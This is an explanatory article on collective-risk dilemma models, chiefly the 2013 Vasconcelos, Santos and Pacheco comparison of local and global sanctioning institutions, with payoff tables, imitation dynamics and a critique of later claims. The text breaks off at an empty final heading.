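# Local versus global sanctioning institutions in collective-risk models

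## What is a collective-risk dilemma, and what makes a sanctioning institution local or global?

A collective-risk dilemma is a game in which the members of a group must jointly reach a target or risk losing whatever they have left. Everyone wants the group to reach the target but would prefer that the others contribute. Researchers use the game as a simplified picture of climate change and similar problems, where each party must give something up to prevent a failure that would hurt them all. One remedy is a sanctioning institution, a body that fines those who do not contribute. A local institution oversees a single small group, while a global one oversees a whole population. Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013), in *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, compared the two in a mathematical model and reported that many local institutions sustain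 more cooperation than one global institution. Their model adds punishers to an older game that grew out of a laboratory experiment.

### The laboratory game

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, asked whether people would reach a collective target when each of them could lose by missing it. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reports a later experiment on the same design, each group had six members with 40 euros each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund. The target was 120 euros, or 20 euros per player. If the group reached it, the players kept whatever they had not contributed, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement meant to help mitigate climate change. If the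 group fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability that the experimenters set at 10, 50 or 90 per cent.

Those probabilities give players rather different incentives. A player who gives a fair share of 20 euros in a successful group keeps 20. If nobody in the group gives anything, a player keeps an average of 36 euros at a 10 per cent risk, 20 euros at 50 per cent and 4 euros at 90 per cent. Meeting the target is clearly worth the money only at the highest risk, and even then only about half of the groups met it. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) point out in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* that contributions rose when the risk was high, but most groups narrowly missed the target. A narrow miss is the worst way to fail, because the players have given up money and still risk losing the rest.

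### One decision instead of ten rounds

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, reduced the ten rounds to a single yes-or-no decision so they could follow the game through a whole population. Each player starts with an endowment *b*. A cooperator contributes a fraction *c* of it, and a defector contributes nothing. If a group of *N* players reaches the threshold of *M* cooperators, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone in the group loses everything with probability *r*, the risk. Vasconcelos and colleagues read *r* as the risk that players perceive, so the payoffs in their model are perceived payoffs.

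The running example has groups of four, a threshold of three, an endowment of 1 and a contribution of 0.1. The table gives one player's average payoff at a risk of 0.5.

| Cooperators among the other three | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Contributing gives the player a higher payoff in only one row, where exactly two of the others contribute. The group then meets the threshold only if the player contributes, so giving up 0.1 removes a risk *r* of losing 1. With zero or one cooperator among the others, the group misses the threshold whatever the player does, and with three it is already safe. Contributing therefore raises the player's expected payoff when *r* times the probability that exactly two others contribute exceeds 0.1.

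Santos and Pacheco give the general form for a large population in which a share *x* cooperates and groups form at random. A cooperator's average payoff exceeds a defector's by *b*(*r*Γ(*x*) − *c*), where Γ(*x*) is the probability that exactly *M* − 1 of the other *N* − 1 members cooperate. In the example, Γ(*x*) = 3*x*²(1 − *x*), because there are three ways to pick the one defector among the other members, each with probability *x*²(1 − *x*). Γ(*x*) peaks at 4/9, when two-thirds of the population cooperate. So without sanctions, cooperators can out-earn defectors at some level of cooperation only if the risk exceeds 0.1 divided by 4/9, which is 0.225.

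Above that level of risk, cooperators earn more than defectors only when their share of the population falls within a middle band. The band runs from about 45 to 84 per cent at a risk of 0.3, and from about 31 to 92 per cent at 0.5. Below the band, cooperation dwindles because too few others contribute for one more contribution to matter. Within the band, cooperation grows. Above the band, many groups have more contributors than they need, and cooperation falls back to the upper edge. The lower edge is a tipping point and the upper edge is a resting point, and a higher risk moves them further apart.

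These numbers depend slightly on how the payoffs define the loss. Santos and Pacheco say that players lose their remaining endowment, but in their formula a cooperator who suffers the loss gives up the full endowment as well as the contribution. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma is better than directly committing mistakes*, a later experiment, uses a payoff formula that puts only the remainder at risk. With that formula, the minimum risk in the example is about 0.21 instead of 0.225.

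Rational players may have reason to cooperate even in a single round. Santos and Pacheco write that they will defect, because defectors earn more than cooperators in any mixed group, but this doesn't seem to follow. In a group with three cooperators and one defector, the defector earns 1 and each cooperator earns 0.9. But a cooperator who switched would make the group miss its target and earn 1 − *r* on average, so she has no reason to switch as long as *r* exceeds 0.1. Similarly, Abou Chakra and Traulsen write that in the ten-round game, when the risk is high, contributions that exactly meet the target can be an equilibrium even if they are unfairly divided, meaning that no player gains by changing course alone. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because one player can't reach the target alone. The game is therefore a coordination problem with a temptation to free-ride,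 and a population that starts with nobody contributing will find it hard to change. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, let the risk and the cost of cooperating change along with behaviour, and still found universal defection, at maximum risk and maximum cost, among the stable outcomes.

Group size affects cooperation even without punishment. Santos and Pacheco varied groups from 4 to 48 players in a population of 50 and found less cooperation in larger groups, both with a fixed threshold of two and with a threshold of half the group. The pivotal condition shows why. With a threshold of three-quarters of the group and a contribution of 0.1, a player's best possible chance of making the deciding contribution falls from 0.44 in groups of four to 0.32 in groups of eight and about 0.145 in groups of forty, so the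 minimum risk rises from 0.225 to 0.31 and then to about 0.69. In groups of a hundred, drawn from a much larger population, the chance peaks at roughly 0.09. This is below the contribution of 0.1, so contributing would lower a player's average payoff even if failure meant certain ruin.

The one-shot game is tractable, but because each player makes a single yes-or-no decision, it cannot show when players choose to contribute. When Abou Chakra and Traulsen simulated the game over several rounds, the behaviour that came to dominate at high risk was to give nothing in the first half and the whole fair share in the second. Vasconcelos and colleagues defend the short horizon by arguing that countries, and the political actors within them, disagree about long-term policy, and that shorter time scales leave decision makers more room to change their minds. Their argument is plausible for climate policy,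 but the short horizon is still a modelling choice.

### How strategies spread

Players in these models imperfectly copy one another instead of calculating their best move. At each step, one randomly chosen player reconsiders her strategy. With a small probability, the exploration rate (called mutation in the papers), she switches to a random strategy. Otherwise, she copies the strategy of another randomly chosen player with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is how much more the other player earns and β measures how strongly earnings influence her.

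Both papers set β at 5. At that value, a player copies someone who earns 0.3 more with a probability of 82 per cent, someone who earns 0.1 more with 62 per cent, and someone who earns 0.03 more with 54 per cent. She sometimes copies someone who earns less. These earnings are averages over all the groups in which a player with a given strategy might land, so a single lucky or unlucky game does not affect them.

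Imitation alone would stop changing the population once everyone happened to play the same strategy. Exploration keeps the population changing indefinitely, and the long-run, or stationary, distribution gives the share of time it spends in each possible composition. A population of 100 players with three strategies has 5,151 such compositions. Santos and Pacheco found that in a population of 50 with an exploration rate of 1 per cent, cooperators were in the majority most of the time when risk was high, whatever the starting point, because chance events carried the population across the tipping point.

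Group achievement is the long-run average share of groups that reach their threshold. If half the population cooperates, 31 per cent of randomly formed groups of four contain at least three cooperators. If 84 per cent cooperate, about 88 per cent of groups do. Group achievement averages this share over every possible composition of the population, weighting each by the time the population spends there. It is easy to compare with laboratory results because it resembles what an experimenter would count. However, a group achievement of 50 per cent could mean that half of the groups succeed at every moment, or that all of them succeed half of the time. The measure also leaves out what players spend on taxes and fines, so a population with high group achievement can still be poorer because of that spending.

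### Who pays for the fines?

Vasconcelos and colleagues set the fine at 0.3 in their main example. Subtracting this fine from every entry in the defector's column of the payoff table makes contributing the better choice in all four rows, whether or not the player's contribution is decisive.

But somebody has to pay for enforcement, and everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) therefore describes the sanctioning system as itself a public good. In the 2013 model, a punisher contributes 0.1 to the good, as any cooperator does, and then pays a tax of 0.03 to the institution. A cooperator who skips the tax gets the same protection and keeps the 0.03, which is called second-order free-riding. The institution fines only defectors, so this cooperator goes unpunished. Because players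 copy those who earn more, her strategy has a slight advantage over the punisher's as long as both are present.

Sigmund and colleagues point out that if second-order free-riders are fined as well, someone must then punish those who fail to punish them, and so on without end. How serious this problem is depends on the form of punishment. In peer punishment, individuals fine defectors themselves after the game and pay for each fine they impose. In pool punishment, the form relevant to sanctioning institutions, players pay into a common fund before they know whether anyone will defect. Sigmund and colleagues compare this to paying for a police force instead of taking the law into one's own hands.

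Paying into a punishment fund in advance is wasteful when there is nobody to fine, because the fund costs the same anyway. But it shows from the start who has not paid for punishment. With peer punishment, when everyone contributes to the public good, no one can tell a punisher from a cooperator who would never punish.

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons*, tested peer and pool punishment with groups of five players. A peer punisher paid 0.50 euros for each person she fined, and each fine cost its target 1 euro. A pool punisher paid 0.50 euros in advance, and every defector then lost 1 euro for each player who had paid. When the pool was the only option and fined only defectors, players rarely funded it. When it also fined cooperators who had not paid into it, players funded it far more often, defection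 fell, and average earnings dropped by about a third. With both forms available and these extra fines in place, most members of a group chose the pool in 87.5 per cent of the last ten rounds. The samples were small, with six groups for the pool alone and eight for the combination, but the pattern agrees with what Sigmund and colleagues had predicted.

Their prediction came from an ordinary public goods game with no threshold and no risk of collective ruin. In that game, pool punishers took over only if the pool fined second-order free-riders and players could choose not to take part. When participation was compulsory, free-riders took over. Even voluntary participation may not be enough, since Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods in large populations*, note that second-order free-riders usually keep pool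 punishment from emerging in very large populations. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, tested systems that fine people who don't pay for punishment before fining defectors, reasoning that an institution has to secure its budget first. Players in the 2013 collective-risk model cannot opt out, and its institutions do not punish second-order free-riders, so something else in the model must sustain those institutions.

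### The scope of the good and the scope of the institution

An institution in the 2013 model can act only if enough punishers fund it. Vasconcelos and colleagues set this minimum, called the quorum, at a quarter of the players concerned. In the running example, a local institution needs one punisher in a group of four, and it fines only the defectors in that group. A global institution in a population of 100 needs 25 punishers, who can be anywhere in the population, and it fines every defector in the population.

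"Local" and "global" describe the scope of the institution, meaning the players whom one institution can fine. The scope of the good, meaning the players who share one threshold and one loss, is a group of four under both kinds of institution. A group that reaches three contributors is therefore safe even if every other group fails, and its success does not protect the others.

| | Each institution fines one group | One institution fines everyone |
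|---|---|---|
| **Each group has its own threshold and loss** | Local institutions in the 2013 model | Global institution in the 2013 model |
| **The whole population shares one threshold and loss** | Regional bodies enforcing parts of a worldwide target | A world body enforcing a worldwide target |

The 2013 comparison covers only the upper row, but a stable climate, which Santos and Pacheco themselves call an indivisible good, belongs in the lower row.

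"Local" also refers to size here and has little to do with place. Groups form at random from the whole population, so their members are not neighbours with a shared history, and a player's average payoff reflects all the groups she might have joined. Santos and Pacheco did model a network in which each player and her direct contacts form a group, and a few well-connected players belong to many groups at once. The network structure raised cooperation when risk was high, but that version had no sanctions.

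Group size further complicates the comparison because it sets both scopes in the upper left cell. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that a local institution becomes global as groups grow towards the size of the population. Smaller groups narrow the institution's reach, but they also give each member a better chance of making the deciding contribution, which favours cooperation even without an institution. A fair test would hold group size fixed and change only the reach of the fines, and the 2013 paper includes that comparison.

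Other work suggests that the fit between the two scopes itself matters. *Punishment institutions selected and sustained through voting and learning* (2022) describes a model in which people adopt costly punishment by voting or by moving to another group. Such institutions face an "existential threat" when the decision to adopt them does not match the scale of the public good, because some free-riding then becomes unavoidable. This mismatch concerns who decides on the institution rather than whom it can fine, but the concern also applies to the lower left cell of the table, where a region that taxes and fines its own members bears the whole cost of doing so and shares the benefit with every region that does not.

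## What did the model comparing local with global institutions find?

Vasconcelos and colleagues gave every group its own threshold and its own loss, and varied only how far an institution's fines could reach. Local institutions did much better than a global one when players perceived little risk, but only slightly better when they perceived more. At a perceived risk of 0.2, an average of 56.6 per cent of groups reached their threshold under local institutions, compared with 0.05 per cent under a global one. At a risk of 0.5, the averages were 97.6 and 95.3 per cent.

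### Payoffs and fines

The model takes the running example of groups of four in a population of 100, and counts punishers as well as cooperators towards the threshold of three. Let *S* be the chance that the members of a group keep their endowment *b*, which is 1 if the group reaches the threshold and 1 − *r* if it falls short. The average payoffs are then:

- cooperator: *bS* − *cb*
- punisher: *bS* − *cb* − *t*
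- defector: *bS* − *F*

Here *cb* is the contribution (0.1, with an endowment of 1), *t* is the tax (0.03) and *F* is the fine a defector pays, which is either 0.3 or zero. The two kinds of institution differ only in when they impose the fine. A local institution fines a defector if there is at least one punisher in the defector's own group, and a global institution does so if there are at least 25 in the whole population.

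At a risk of 0.2, the payoffs come to the following.

| | Group reaches the threshold | Group falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Punisher | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Defector who escapes the fine | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Defector who pays the fine | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A defector who escapes the fine earns the most in her group, and one who pays it earns the least. Without sanctions, contributing can benefit a player only if the risk is at least about 0.225, so at a risk of 0.2 cooperation depends on the fines.

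Punishers pay the tax even when there are too few of them for the institution to act. Once the quorum is met, each defector is fined 0.3, regardless of the number of punishers or defectors. One punisher in a group of four can therefore pay 0.03 to fine three defectors a total of 0.9, and 25 punishers in the population can pay 0.75 to fine 75 defectors a total of 22.5. Under both institutions, fines can total up to thirty times the tax, so neither has a built-in advantage of scale.

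Local and global institutions differ in how the threat of a fine grows as punishers become more common. Under local institutions, a defector's average fine depends on her chance of landing in a randomly formed group that includes a punisher.

| Punishers in the population of 100 | Average fine per defector, local institutions | Average fine per defector, global institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
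| 10 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The global institution is harsher than local ones once it exists. But with 24 punishers it fines no one, while local institutions with the same number already fine more than half of the defectors.

### Following the population through time

Players revise their strategies by the imitation rule of the earlier models, with β again at 5. The exploration rate is 1 in 100, and a player who explores is equally likely to pick either of the other two strategies. The chance that a single step turns a defector into a punisher, for example, is

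(*i*<sub>D</sub>/100) × [0.99 × (*i*<sub>P</sub>/99) × 1/(1 + e^(−5(*f*<sub>P</sub> − *f*<sub>D</sub>))) + 0.01/2]

where *i*<sub>D</sub> and *i*<sub>P</sub> are the numbers of defectors and punishers, and *f*<sub>D</sub> and *f*<sub>P</sub> are their average payoffs. The first factor is the chance that the player who reconsiders is a defector. Inside the brackets, the first term is the chance that she meets a punisher and copies her, and the second is the chance that she becomes a punisher at random.

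Five more formulas of the same form cover the other possible switches. Together, the six formulas determine the population's stationary distribution, which Vasconcelos and colleagues calculated directly. Many earlier analyses simplified this step by assuming that exploration is so rare that at most two strategies are ever present at once. The 2013 calculation doesn't need that assumption, which matters because the question is how three strategies interact.

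Besides group achievement, the paper reports a measure called institutions prevalence. For local institutions, this is the long-run average share of groups that contain enough punishers. For a global institution, it is the share of time in which the population contains enough punishers.

### Low risk and high risk

A group achievement of 0.05 per cent means that one group in two thousand succeeds. A population of 100 players with a steady six contributors would do about as well, and it would need a steady 65 to match the 56.6 per cent achieved with local institutions. These are only equivalents, because the simulated populations fluctuate.

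When risk is 0.2, defection is widespread most of the time under the global institution. Under local institutions, the population settles into a mix of many cooperators and enough punishers to keep defectors from taking over, because some groups can have a working institution even when most do not. This is a large improvement, though more than 40% of groups still miss the threshold.

At a risk of 0.5, institutions have much less room to improve outcomes, because most groups succeed without one. The population stays close to a mixture of cooperators and defectors, with few punishers. Local institutions raise the share of groups that succeed by only 2.3 percentage points compared with a global one, though this cuts the share that fail by about half, from 4.7 to 2.4 per cent.

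Vasconcelos and colleagues also ran the model with no institution. They found that a global institution improved on this baseline marginally at best, which they call surprising because most climate agreements try to involve all countries at once. In the press release *'Punish thy neighbor'* (2013), issued by the Portuguese organisation Ciencia Viva, Pacheco more bluntly describes global punishment as "almost like applying no punishment", which is a fair description of the model's output. The release also claims that cooperation on climate will only be possible at the regional or domestic level, which the model does not support even if its assumptions are accepted. At a risk of 0.5, 95.3 per cent of groups succeed with a global institution, mostly because players fear the loss.

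Players also gain less than the jump from 0.05 to 56.6 per cent suggests. At a risk of 0.2, players in an all-defector population keep 0.8 each on average, because the loss occurs only one time in five. If 56.6 per cent of groups succeed, at least 42 per cent of players must be contributing, since every successful group of four needs three contributors. The average player then keeps at most 0.87 before taxes and fines, so local institutions raise average earnings by roughly 0.07 at most. That gain would disappear if a quarter of the players were paying the fine at any given time, because the model does not return fines to anyone.

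### How long do institutions last?

Vasconcelos and colleagues report that local institutions prevail for longer than a global one, and they link the local institutions' success to this resilience. Their measure supports a slightly weaker claim, because prevalence is an average over time and can be the same whether one institution lasts a long time or many come and go.

Prevalence also measures different things in the two cases. With ten punishers among the hundred players, local prevalence is about 35 per cent, because that share of randomly formed groups contains at least one punisher, while global prevalence is zero. A higher local figure is therefore partly due to local institutions needing fewer punishers to exist, which is a real advantage in the model but isn't the same as durability.

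Vasconcelos and colleagues found that both local and global institutions became more common and more effective as they raised the exploration rate from near zero to 5 per cent, at a risk of 0.3. Exploration keeps all three strategies present in the population, which makes it more likely that there are enough punishers. They link high exploration to situations in which people change their decisions more often, and suggest that this is relevant to politics, where many conflicting factors affect what people decide.

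Some of this effect is mechanical, because raising the exploration rate pulls the population towards a random mixture of strategies whatever the institutions do. If players always switched at random and never imitated anyone, on average a third of them would be punishers, above the global quorum of a quarter, and two-thirds would be contributors, enough for 59 per cent of groups to reach the threshold. Exploration is hard to interpret as governments reassessing their policies, because a player who explores ignores how well her old strategy was working.

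The press release *'Punish thy neighbor'* wrongly says that players change their behaviour more often under local institutions, and suggests that this is probably because these institutions have shorter-term goals. In the model, the researchers set the exploration rate to the same value for both kinds of institution.

### Punishers against defectors

In the supplement, Vasconcelos and colleagues removed the cooperators to see how punishers would do without second-order free-riders. This version has a population of 40 in groups of ten, with a threshold of five contributors and a quorum of three punishers. The tax is 0.02 and the fine is only 0.1.

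Even when the risk was zero, so that nobody had anything to lose by missing the threshold, defectors were in the minority for a significant amount of the time. Defectors always earn more than punishers, because a punisher pays 0.12 in contribution and tax while a defector pays at most 0.1 in fines. But where the institution acts, the gap is only 0.02, which is small enough to make imitation almost random. The fines reduce the pull towards defection to about half its strength without reversing it, so defectors can still become the minority by chance.

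As the risk rose, punishers became more common. They could establish themselves against defectors at a lower risk than ordinary cooperators could, and the tipping point they had to cross was also lower. These results cover only local institutions, so they show that fines help but not whether local or global institutions work better.

The supplement also varies the tax and the fine. Punishment declines as the tax rises, and it declines sooner when the fine is small. According to one passage, a small increase in the tax can "drastically wipe-out defection". That can't be right given the payoffs above, because a higher tax makes punishers poorer and doesn't affect defectors. The two terms seem to be swapped, since the sentence makes sense if it refers to the fine.

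### Does the result depend on groups of four?

A quorum of one is about the most favourable quorum for local institutions, so it matters whether their advantage extends to larger groups. Vasconcelos and colleagues repeated the comparison for several group sizes, keeping the threshold at three-quarters of the group and the local quorum at one-quarter. In a group of 20, for example, success would require 15 contributors, and a local institution would require five punishers. The global quorum stayed at 25 punishers in the population for every group size.

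Local institutions kept a significant advantage over global ones across a wide range of group sizes. For any given size, they reached higher group achievement at lower levels of risk. This is the paper's clearest evidence for the effect of scope, since group size is fixed within each comparison. The advantage was largest with many small groups, and the authors expect it to vanish as groups approach the size of the population.

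When the groups are large enough for an institution to be global, the threshold and the loss are global too, so enlarging the groups never produces many local institutions serving one global good.

### What the authors concluded, then and later

Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that many institutions provide better conditions than a single global one, both for cooperation and for keeping the institutions going. They stress that this matters most where fear of disaster is not enough to make people cooperate, and that the mechanism works best in small groups. They acknowledge that neither kind of institution is robust to free-riding. They suggest that it might be easier to coordinate in many small groups or climate blocks first, and to aim at larger agreements afterwards if these are still needed.

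Applying the model to the climate depends on an assumption, stated in the supplement, that cooperation in the small games will ultimately decide whether the long-term problem is solved. The model has no equation connecting the groups' success to a shared climate.

Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos (2014), in *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization*, repeated the 2013 comparison with the same parameters as part of a broader review. They added no new evidence on sanctions but made stronger claims. They predicted that the local advantage would hold "for all values of risk and group sizes", although according to the 2013 supplement it should disappear in very large groups. The 2013 paper described marginal improvements from global institutions, whereas the review concluded that global institutions such as the UN do not increase the odds of overcoming climate change. This conclusion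 goes well beyond the results, because the only thing in the model that resembles the UN is a body that levies one fixed fine on everybody.

The review is more careful in other respects. Pacheco and colleagues list what their model leaves out, including differences in wealth, contributions of varying size, and players who respond to what others do. They also examine uncertainty about the threshold. In groups of eight with an average threshold of four, they let the true threshold vary by up to 2.75 in either direction and find that this uncertainty can lead a cooperative population to defect. That version of the model has no punishers, so it doesn't test whether local institutions would prevent the collapse of cooperation.

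*Cooperation Dynamics of Polycentric Climate Governance* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2015) described a set of polycentric sanctioning institutions as "more efficient than a single global institution". The 2013 results support this if efficiency means that more groups reach their threshold. Group achievement can't show whether polycentric institutions get more for what people spend, because the measure excludes taxes and fines.

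Vasconcelos, the first author, gives the most cautious restatement in his doctoral thesis, *Emergence and Self-organization of Cooperation* (2016). He maintains that many small institutions deter defection better than one global institution, but adds that they suffer, to a smaller extent, from most of the same problems, including sensitivity to uncertainty and to how much risk people perceive. He calls for field tests and asks up to what scale local institutions could keep their costs proportional to their size. The 2013 model assumes this proportionality, since its quorum is a quarter of the players at every scale and each punisher always pays the same tax.

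## Why do many small institutions hold where one large one collapses?

Local institutions start to deter defectors while punishers are still rare, whereas a global institution does nothing until it meets its quorum. Once a global institution has driven out the defectors, the punishers who fund it decline as cooperators who pay no tax spread. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this rise and fall in words and diagrams. They do not give the arithmetic, so the calculations below reconstruct it for the running example from their payoffs and imitation rule.

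### How the threat of a fine grows

A defector in a group of four has three companions, drawn at random from the other 99 players. If 10 of those 99 are punishers, the chance that none of her companions is a punisher is 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97, or about 72 per cent, so the chance that at least one is a punisher is about 28 per cent. The fine is 0.3, so her expected loss is about 0.083.

The fine of 0.083 is an average. In any one group, a defector pays either 0.3 or nothing. Players in the model compare average earnings over all the groups they might land in, so the threat of a fine grows smoothly as punishers are added. The first punisher in the population adds about 0.009 to the expected local fine, and the 25th adds about 0.005.

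Once there are 13 punishers, the expected local fine exceeds the 0.1 that a cooperator contributes, so a defector earns less than a cooperator on average, even if one more contribution would never decide whether a group succeeds. Once there are 17, the expected fine exceeds 0.13, a punisher's contribution plus the tax, so a defector also earns less than a punisher on average.

The global fine is still zero at this point. A global institution is a stronger deterrent than local ones once it exists, so the difficulty is reaching 25 punishers and keeping that many.

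Local fines can help even when they are much smaller than the contribution, because the risk of collective loss already offsets part of it. If the risk is 0.2 and 67 of the 100 players contribute, contributing raises a player's chance of being in a successful group by about 44 percentage points, which is worth 0.0875 to her. A cooperator still earns 0.0125 less than an unpunished defector. Two punishers produce an expected local fine of 0.018, which is enough to close that gap.

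The gradual rise also makes it much easier for punishment to spread from a small beginning. Suppose one player in a population of defectors becomes a punisher, the risk is 0.2, and players only imitate one another from then on. The chance that punishers grow from 1 to 25 before dying out is roughly one in five million under a global institution and roughly one in 1,150 under local institutions. Punishers start at nearly the same disadvantage in both cases, but under local institutions the disadvantage shrinks with each new punisher and becomes an advantage once there are 16 punishers. In the full model, exploration raises both chances because it keeps supplying new punishers.

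### Why punishers always earn less than cooperators

Neither kind of institution removes the temptation to let others pay for it. Take a cooperator and a punisher in the same population. Each of them contributes, and each faces the same number of contributors among the other 99 players. Their groups therefore succeed equally often, and neither of them ever pays a fine. The tax is the only difference left, so

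*f*<sub>P</sub> = *f*<sub>C</sub> − *t*

where *f*<sub>P</sub> and *f*<sub>C</sub> are the average payoffs of punishers and cooperators. The gap is exactly 0.03 in every population that contains both. It doesn't matter whether the institution is local or global, or whether it is fining anyone.

*Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) analyses a pool-punishment game without a collective-risk threshold, in which the institution also needs a minimum number of punishers. A population of only punishers is stable there if each punisher's share of the institution's cost is smaller than the penalty on cooperators who don't pay it, and if that share plus the contribution is smaller than the penalty on defectors. The 2013 model easily meets the second condition, since the share plus the contribution is 0.13 and the penalty is 0.3. It can't meet the first, because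 it doesn't penalise cooperators. Ozono and colleagues similarly call any system that punishes only defectors a social dilemma in its own right, in which rational players neither cooperate nor support the system.

However, players in the 2013 model imitate imperfectly, so an earnings gap of 0.03 affects them only weakly. Pacheco and colleagues give the net pull between two strategies as tanh(β*d*/2), where *d* is the difference in earnings and β is the strength of imitation. This is close to β*d*/2 for small differences and levels off at 1 for large ones. With β at 5, a difference of 0.03 gives a pull of 0.075. Punishers earn at least 0.17 more than defectors who are certain to pay the fine, which gives a pull of at least 0.40. Punishers therefore gain on these defectors more than five times as fast as they lose to cooperators, provided the defectors and cooperators are equally common.

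### The rise and fall of the global institution

At a risk of 0.2, a population under a global institution spends nearly all its time close to universal defection. Exploration keeps about two cooperators and one or two punishers in the population, and imitation removes them about as fast as they appear.

If the number of punishers reaches 25 by chance, every defector is fined 0.3. Defectors then earn at least 0.17 less than punishers and at least 0.2 less than cooperators, so they switch in large numbers. Within several hundred steps almost everyone contributes, and exploration keeps only about one defector in the population at a time.

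The institution then starts to lose its funding. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that cooperators now outcompete punishers, who are paying for an institution that "has become useless". The payoff gap suggests a slightly different account, because punishers had earned 0.03 less than cooperators all along. While there were many defectors to convert, punishers gained more from them than they lost to cooperators, but once the defectors are gone, punishers only lose.

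The decline is slow because the gap is small. The number of punishers takes about 3,300 steps on average to fall from 80 to 24, and each player reconsiders her strategy about 33 times in that period. Meanwhile, the institution looks entirely successful, because nearly every group reaches its threshold and there is hardly anyone to fine.

When the 25th punisher stops paying, the fine disappears for everyone at once. Nearly every group is safe at this point, so a defector earns about 0.1 more than a cooperator and 0.13 more than a punisher. Chance may lift the number of punishers back over the quorum for a while, but on average the number falls whether it is above or below the quorum. Defection spreads again, most slowly when about two-thirds of the players contribute, because a cooperator then earns only 0.0125 less than a defector. At a risk of 0.2, nothing reverses the spread of defection.

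The global institution does collapse, but the bigger problem is probably that it hardly ever forms. Almost every group succeeds while the institution is working, yet long-run group achievement at this risk is only 0.05 per cent. The population can so spend no more than about one step in 2,000 under a working global institution. If each episode lasts 3,300 steps, episodes must be at least 6.6 million steps apart on average.

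### What keeps local institutions going?

Punishers lose to cooperators under local institutions too, but exploration replaces them, with some help from imperfect imitation. When almost everyone contributes, punishers gradually become cooperators, while exploration turns a few players into punishers regardless of their earnings. With an exploration rate of 1 per cent, the two flows balance at about six punishers in 100.

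That number depends heavily on assumptions about how players learn. With an exploration rate of 0.1 per cent, the balance falls below one punisher, and with 5 per cent it rises to about 19. This agrees with the 2013 finding that institutions become more common as exploration increases. If players always copied the better earner, an exploration rate of 1 per cent would leave fewer than one punisher on average.

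A global institution needs 25 punishers, so six are too few to sustain one, but six give local institutions an expected fine of about 0.05. The table shows where a population tends to settle given imitation, exploration, fines and risk. It also compares the share of successful groups at that point with the long-run average that Vasconcelos and colleagues report.

| Risk | Institution | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Successful groups at this point | Reported group achievement |
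|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Local | 6 | 80 | 14 | 91% | 56.6% |
| 0.2 | Global | 2 | 2 | 96 | under 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | Local | 6 | 87 | 7 | 98% | 97.6% |
| 0.5 | Global | 6 | 84 | 10 | 95% | 95.3% |

Very few punishers are needed to keep defectors from taking over. In the top row, only about 22 per cent of groups contain a punisher, yet 91 per cent reach their threshold. Cooperators earn about 0.011 more than defectors at this point, so defection doesn't spread. If a global institution replaced the local ones while everyone kept the same strategy, the fines would stop and defectors would earn about 0.041 more than cooperators.

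Punishers have the lowest payoff in that population, 0.03 below cooperators and about 0.019 below defectors. They persist because new ones keep appearing by exploration and because other players are slow to notice that punishing earns less. Local institutions therefore persist even though they don't solve second-order free-riding. Their stability is weaker than the word "resilience" suggests, since it would fail if players were better at recognising which strategy earns most.

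The reported average of 56.6 per cent is well below 91 per cent because the population can also settle near universal defection. There, two punishers in 100 produce an expected fine of only 0.018, which is much too small to make contributing worthwhile. The cooperative state also has so few punishers that chance can remove most of them for a time, and the population may then slide back towards defection. If nearly all successes occur in the cooperative state, the population spends roughly three-fifths of its time there.

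A later model helps check this explanation because it changes the tax that drives punishers out. *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* (Couto, Pacheco and Santos, 2020) used the same main parameters but let the fine, and then also the tax, rise with the number of defectors in a group. The average fine and tax stayed the same, so the sanctions were not harsher on average. With fixed fines and taxes and a risk of 0.15, the population still spent much of its time near universal defection, even under local institutions. Graduating the fine considerably increased the number of cooperators but had little effect on the number of punishers.

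Punishers became much more common only when Couto and colleagues made the tax graduated as well. Punishers then pay almost nothing when there are few defectors, and they can coexist with cooperators instead of slowly disappearing. At low risk, this version more than tripled group achievement compared with fixed fines and taxes, as one would expect if the fixed tax gradually weakens the institutions. Couto and colleagues also found that many small institutions still did better than one global institution, but this is not independent confirmation because the two models share authors and most of their structure.

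### Why does the difference almost disappear at high risk?

Players at a risk of 0.5 have a strong reason to contribute even if nobody fines them. With 67 contributors in the population, contributing again raises a player's chance of success by about 44 percentage points, but that increase is now worth about 0.22 instead of 0.0875. Because this is more than twice the contribution, the population can settle at a high level of cooperation whatever the institution.

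Exploration again keeps about six punishers in the population. Under a global institution they have no effect, so the results are close to those with no institution: about 90 players contribute, and 95 per cent of groups succeed. Under local institutions, the same six punishers impose an expected fine of about 0.05 on defectors, which raises the number of contributors to about 93 and the share of successful groups to 98 per cent.

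The expected fine is therefore about the same at both levels of risk, but it matters more at a risk of 0.2, where whether cooperation can last depends on it. At 0.5, the fine removes about three of the ten remaining defectors.

These settling points are also close to the published averages, because at high risk the population rarely leaves the cooperative state after reaching it.

### What happens as groups grow?

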